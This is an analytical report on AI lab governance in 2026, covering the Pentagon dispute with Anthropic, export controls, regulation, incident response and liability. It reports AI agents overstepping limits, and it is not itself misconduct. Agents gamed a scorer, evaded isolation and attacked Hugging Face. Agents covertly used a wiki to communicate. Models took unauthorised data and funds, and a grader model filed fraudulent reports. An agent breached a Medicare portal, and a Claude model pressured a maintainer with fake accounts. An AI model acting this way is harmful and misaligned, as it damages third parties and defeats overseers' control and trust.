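US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

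Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

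In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal weapons. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, for three months, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

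A military operation made the talks harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

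On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As the judge later pointed out, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

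Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

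### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could then work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained.

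The final rulings came within a month of each other.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
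| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, because Anthropic was able to respond later |
| Result | Overturned the designation and the wider ban | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no switch to disable Claude remotely, but the judges said the military would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that the California ruling underrates the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

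That concern is reasonable, and Anthropic never disputed that it would justify buying from another company. It is a weaker reason for calling Anthropic a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. If the ability to shape a model through training is enough to make a supplier a security risk, almost any AI supplier could be called one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

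The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's earlier ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

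### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, while saying that the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied mainly on existing laws and Pentagon policies cited in the contract, rather than adding its own prohibitions. It also kept its models on cloud servers with its own safeguards, and said that staff with security clearances would stay involved.

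Critics pointed out that US law lets agencies buy a lot of personal data about Americans, so a promise to obey the law might permit much of what Anthropic feared. Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a similar deal. The contract said the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

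Amodei attacked OpenAI's arrangement in a memo to staff, calling its safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". The memo leaked on 4 March, and he apologised for its tone. The government later cited it in court as a reason to distrust him. Judge Lin wasn't persuaded, because nothing suggested that officials had seen the memo when they made their decision. She gave weight to Amodei's polite emails to the Pentagon, which made it harder to believe that Anthropic had become hostile. A chief executive in a dispute like this should assume that a judge will read every message.

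OpenAI says it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude on military systems. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a supplier publicly reserving the right to refuse than to a supplier having control.

### When Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government restricted an Anthropic product for everyone, including customers with no connection to defence. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also offered Mythos 5, which had similar capabilities and fewer safeguards, to selected organisations.

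The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

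Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, officials were acting on a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards that led it to identify security flaws. Amazon is both a large shareholder in Anthropic and a competitor.

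Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) repeats a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

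The government had not published the order or its evidence when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous the flaw was. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

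On 26 June the Commerce Department let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic agreed to let the government test new frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was not publicly known which technical changes, if any, had satisfied the department.

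OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In late June it released the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step towards wider release. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models, but after Anthropic's experience a lab could hardly treat such a request as optional.

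Heads of Chinese labs have less freedom to argue. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public any AI service that could influence opinion.

### Three proposals for regulation

Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in the five weeks to mid-July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on most of the structure:

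- Independent outsiders would test frontier models before release.
- A single body would set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.
- The United States would lead, in place of a patchwork of state or rival national rules.
- The rules would cover only the small number of most capable models.

They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the authority to block a release. He had said much the same in June, when Anthropic objected to the order against Fable but accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

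The plans only partly fit the idea that the labs want regulation to keep competitors out. A start-up with a small model would be exempt, so the rules would mainly burden the three men's own companies. But a new company trying to build a frontier model would need a certificate from a body that the established labs had helped to design. A single national body could also spare the established labs from stricter state laws. Amodei's agency would be the costliest of the plans for Anthropic, because officials could stop it from selling a model it had already paid to build.

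### The White House Accord

Congress did not create such an agency. On 29 September 2026 the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to AI that surpasses people.

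The first deadlines came two months later. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may not know at first what they are supposed to check.

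*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the arrangement as companies regulating themselves, and potentially each other, outside formal government monitoring. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, and critics have found the same weakness in Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators.

But the government has other ways to pressure a company. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The White House then declared that reporting security incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional", though Trump had endorsed a voluntary system a few weeks earlier. The government had already shown that it could cancel contracts and restrict who could use a model. Those powers make the Accord harder to ignore than its text suggests,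 but companies can't be sure what will provoke the government to use them.

### Lobbying, elections and gifts of shares

Labs also lobby the government. According to federal disclosures for 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying, compared with about $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was more than six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. The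 New York Times reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

The donations make the three explanations of the labs' warnings harder to tell apart. Anthropic is paying to support rules that would bind it, which is consistent with sincere concern, but it also hopes to shape those rules. OpenAI itself does not fund Leading the Future, but voters are unlikely to distinguish between the company and its president. A chief executive who wants to stay out of party politics also has to agree on limits with the other senior managers.

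Some of the largest offers involve shares. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX. Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund. That might spread AI's profits more widely, but the government would then be OpenAI's customer, regulator and shareholder. Officials deciding whether to delay a release would know that a delay could reduce the value of the public's stake.

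### How a remark becomes a political problem

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

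Amodei's distinction is sensible, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without ruling anyone. But he drew it after the accusation, when it sounded like a retreat. The story also mixed what some employees expected to happen with what they thought should happen and what Amodei had said about narrower uses. Most readers would have attributed all three claims to Anthropic. His rivals could gain from the confusion by stating a principle that almost everyone accepts.

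A chief executive cannot prevent this by forbidding staff to discuss the distant future, because a lab needs those discussions and a ban would probably leak too. It would help if the company published a plain account of which decisions it thinks people must always keep. With such an account, Amodei could have pointed to a position he had taken before anyone attacked him.

### When a government asks for what the company forbids

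A chief executive's options depend on whether the government is negotiating a purchase, making an informal request or giving a legal order.

In a negotiation, the company can refuse and give up the business, or it can offer a narrower exception. An exception should specify in advance the uses it covers and who in the government can authorise them, because commanders can plan around a fixed rule but will not want to telephone a supplier during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

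An informal request is harder to handle, because officials may not say what will happen if the company declines. If Amodei had withdrawn Fable voluntarily, Anthropic might have had time to warn its customers and kept the safer features running. But he would also have accepted that an undisclosed report was enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A reasonable compromise would be a short, public restriction on the disputed feature, in return for the evidence in writing and a date for reviewing the restriction.

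A company has less choice when it receives a legal order. It can comply, say publicly that it disagrees and challenge the order in court, as Anthropic did at various points in 2026. Ignoring it would expose the company and its employees to penalties and undermine a chief executive who has asked governments to regulate AI. If obeying would cause serious harm, the chief executive can resign or withdraw the product altogether, though the government might use the Defense Production Act to prevent a withdrawal.

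The company can also change its policy. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. It then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but it should announce the change before signing a contract that depends on it, so that staff and the board have time to object.

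Before refusing, a chief executive should tell the board what the refusal could cost beyond the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the California court that the full set of penalties could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic could survive that loss, but a smaller lab with the same principles might have had to give in or find a buyer before either court ruled.

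## Responding to harm and answering for it in law

When a frontier model causes harm, the chief executive has to decide what to shut down and whom to tell, often before anyone understands what happened. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside OpenAI during training and testing, with no customers involved, and reached other people's computer systems.

### The steps after a serious incident

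OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's internal incident response plan. Staff may first learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. They judge how serious it is, contain it and look for the cause, then work out which authorities they must inform. The framework does not specify which decisions go to Sam Altman. In any lab, some decisions have to go to the chief executive because they involve large costs or the company's relations with governments.

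| Step | What staff do | What the chief executive decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Check the alert and judge its severity | How serious an alert must be to reach the chief executive the same day |
| Containment | Stop the agent, cut off its access and keep the records | Whether to halt other training or withdraw a product |
| Finding the cause | Reconstruct what the model did and why | Whether to invite outside investigators, and what they may see and publish |
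| Telling those affected | Reach whoever is responsible for the affected system | Whether to call the head of that organisation or government |
| Reporting to authorities | Work out which laws and deadlines apply | Whether to report when the law is unclear |
| Public account | Establish which facts are firm enough to publish | When to publish, and whether to admit fault |
| Repair | Fix the weakness and help those affected | How much to spend, and when the work can restart |

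The steps overlap. A lab can warn the owner of a damaged system long before it knows why its model misbehaved.

Staff should be able to contain harm without waiting for the chief executive. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but an engineer on duty at night no longer has to justify stopping an expensive training run. The rule will work only if the chief executive does not blame people for stopping a run that turns out to be fine.

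### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI wrote that rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. None alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

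OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The agents caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know how important those messages were, and they repaired the system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

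OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew. Its more serious failure was that it took about seven weeks to treat one team's warning as a company-wide emergency. OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but was not using it on these tests.

Repairing harm can involve negotiating with the victim. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and asked them to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of compute to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Only the chief executive or the board could agree to a request of that size.

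Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they had to be free to say whether it had removed anything important. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot settle whether managers should have acted sooner, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside its scope.

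METR has since called for deeper investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the lab's remedies would work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these could take weeks or months. A chief executive who agrees to one may have to keep a model on hold for that long.

### Incidents that took longer to come out

OpenAI was slower to disclose another case. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had said nothing for weeks about its agents using the wiki as a message board. OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. It said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is model behaviour that goes against what the developers want. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms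 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed a European code with deadlines for reporting some serious incidents.

On 16 September, OpenAI set out a voluntary disclosure process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published its first six reports. A month later it had reported 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

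A public list gives researchers and governments something to examine, but OpenAI chooses what goes on it. The list also makes OpenAI look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Directors of a lab that publishes less should ask how many past runs the lab has searched before they are reassured by a short list.

An incident can also start during outside testing. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and explains that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards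 off.

When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model was no less likely to attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were also more likely to say that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Before a test like this, the lab and the tester should agree on who will stop it if something goes wrong and who will contact any outsider it affects.

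### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that the agency uses to publish Medicare statistics. The main dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

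| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
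| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify Australia's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach at the United Nations |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

The government received the email 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to find out what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared its early findings.

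The wish to be accurate is understandable, since first reports of a breach are often wrong. But the government portal was vulnerable regardless of why the agent had used it, and for those 29 days OpenAI knew about a weakness that someone else could have exploited. A short warning in August would have let the agency fix it.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. A company whose own model has exploited a flaw in a website should telephone a senior official and keep trying until someone answers, rather than write to a public inbox as a stranger who noticed the flaw might reasonably do. The agency's slow response then added several days to the delay.

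Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. The public record does not show whether Altman knew about it. If he did, he missed an easy opportunity to tell the government. If staff had recorded the breach before the meeting but had not told him, OpenAI's system for informing its chief executive had failed.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the breach and the company's response to it. The company agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Albanese then said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI had found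 no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, so the direct damage appears small. The political effects were larger, as the government set up a taskforce and the case strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

### What the reporting laws require

State and European laws can lead to fines, unlike the voluntary White House Accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of any critical safety incident.

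New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers can already register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A lab that operates across the United States will have to comply with all three laws.

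The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
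|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | From two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

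California, New York and the EU fine the company rather than its chief executive. OpenAI has made one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for the European code. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Altman still decides how much staff and money the two subsidiaries get for this work.

The American fines are tiny for a successful lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A lab in the United States has more to fear from the publicity and from private lawsuits that use the violation as evidence. A European fine could hurt, since three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

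### Which deadlines applied to the Medicare breach

Reporting deadlines generally run from the day a company learns of an incident, so none of these laws would have penalised OpenAI for the weeks before it discovered the breach. Counting from 12 August, the latest day its security team could have recorded the breach, the deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Rules | Deadline | Did they apply? |
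|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 15 August | No, the act was not yet in force |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful, because the model was for internal use and the breach was in Australia |
| California, SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not, because of how the law defines an incident |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three. But California's definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reading files from a statistics website would hardly qualify. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls.

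The larger gap is that these rules require a lab to inform a regulator but not the victim. OpenAI could have reported the breach to officials in Sacramento and Brussels on time without telling Services Australia. A chief executive can close that gap by requiring the lab to tell the owner of any affected system, for example within 72 hours of confirming unauthorised access.

### Protection for whistleblowers

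If a lab does not report an incident, regulators may still learn of it from an employee. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The lab may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate, or use a contract to stop them. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

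Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter. A chief executive would therefore find it hard to claim ignorance of a problem that staff had reported this way.

SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover researchers who build models but have no role in managing risk, though other California law protects employees generally when they report suspected illegality to the government. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those who may receive a report. The limits on who may receive a report matter in disputes like the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, which partly concerned contact with outside groups. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorised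 disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct.

### The duty to monitor critical risks

Directors and senior managers have a duty to watch for disaster, and they can also be sued for failing in it. Delaware courts applied this duty to the directors of Blue Bell Creameries in 2019 and to senior managers at McDonald's in 2023. In the McDonald's case, the court noted that a senior manager usually has to watch only their own part of the business, but a chief executive's responsibility covers the whole company.

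Boeing's case is the closest precedent for a technology that can kill many people at once. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, arguing that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and left managers to decide when to raise it. A Delaware judge found the argument convincing and allowed the main claim to proceed in September 2021. Two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

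The directors' insurers paid the settlement to Boeing. Shareholders bring this kind of claim on behalf of the company, so the families of the dead received nothing from it. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with safety experience.

Such cases are hard to win because shareholders have to prove bad faith, which usually means showing that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored serious warnings. A board that studied a danger and made a poor decision is not liable. OpenAI had monitoring, a response plan and a safety committee before the Hugging Face attack, so its directors would probably have had a good defence, even though the warning from late May did not reach the right people. That defence will be weaker next time, because after 19 published incidents directors cannot claim that the board was never warned about agents breaking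 into other people's systems.

A stock market listing creates a further risk. The chief executive of a listed company must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Investors can also sue if a company describes a danger as possible when it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data, and it kept this quiet. Shareholders sued its parent company, Alphabet, over its reports to investors. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million. Dario Amodei now has to consider this risk whenever Anthropic learns of a serious incident shortly before it reports to investors.

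### Lawsuits over users' deaths

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that Altman had overridden safety staff to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. That November, lawyers filed seven more cases against OpenAI and Altman, four of them over suicides.

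A chief executive is not personally liable for everything the company does. The families must show that Altman himself took part in the wrongful conduct, for instance by ordering a release after staff told him the model was unsafe. Records of release decisions therefore matter to both sides. A written reason for overruling the testers could protect a chief executive who had weighed their advice seriously, and would damage the defense of one who had not.

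Even if a court found against the chief executive, he might not pay the damages himself. Companies usually pay their executives' legal costs and can often cover a judgment if the executive acted in good faith. Naming Altman as a defendant still gives the families a way to seek his messages and testimony, and it puts pressure on OpenAI to settle.

Criminal liability is less likely when an agent acts without instructions. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking with AI is unclear, because the offence depends on knowingly breaking into a system. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A lab that keeps running the same tests after repeated break-ins would find it harder to argue that it did not intend them.

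### Lawsuits over a lab's purpose and direction

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given the organisation about $38 million, and later asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

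The verdict left open whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The case revealed evidence that the public would otherwise not have seen, including Ilya Sutskever's testimony about Altman's dismissal and Zico Kolter's about delayed releases. A chief executive who wins in court may still be unable to control what outsiders learn about the company.

In another case, non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the non-profits want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

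California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of it. An organisation may qualify if it had to spend resources responding to the practice. Even then, a judge might well leave a decision this large to Congress, so the suit is unlikely to stop AI development. But it shows how a chief executive's public warnings can become evidence, since a leader who has said a product could cause extinction cannot easily argue that nobody foresaw the danger.

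### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

None of those non-profits could sue Anthropic merely for neglecting its public benefit purpose, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring that claim. The minimum stake in a listed company is $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83, which many investment funds could afford. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need a combined 2% of the company, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

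The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft both hold large enough stakes to sue OpenAI, but the Foundation can replace the directors instead, and Microsoft invested to make money. Apart from shareholders, California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its safety promises, and Anthropic's trustees can act through the directors they choose.

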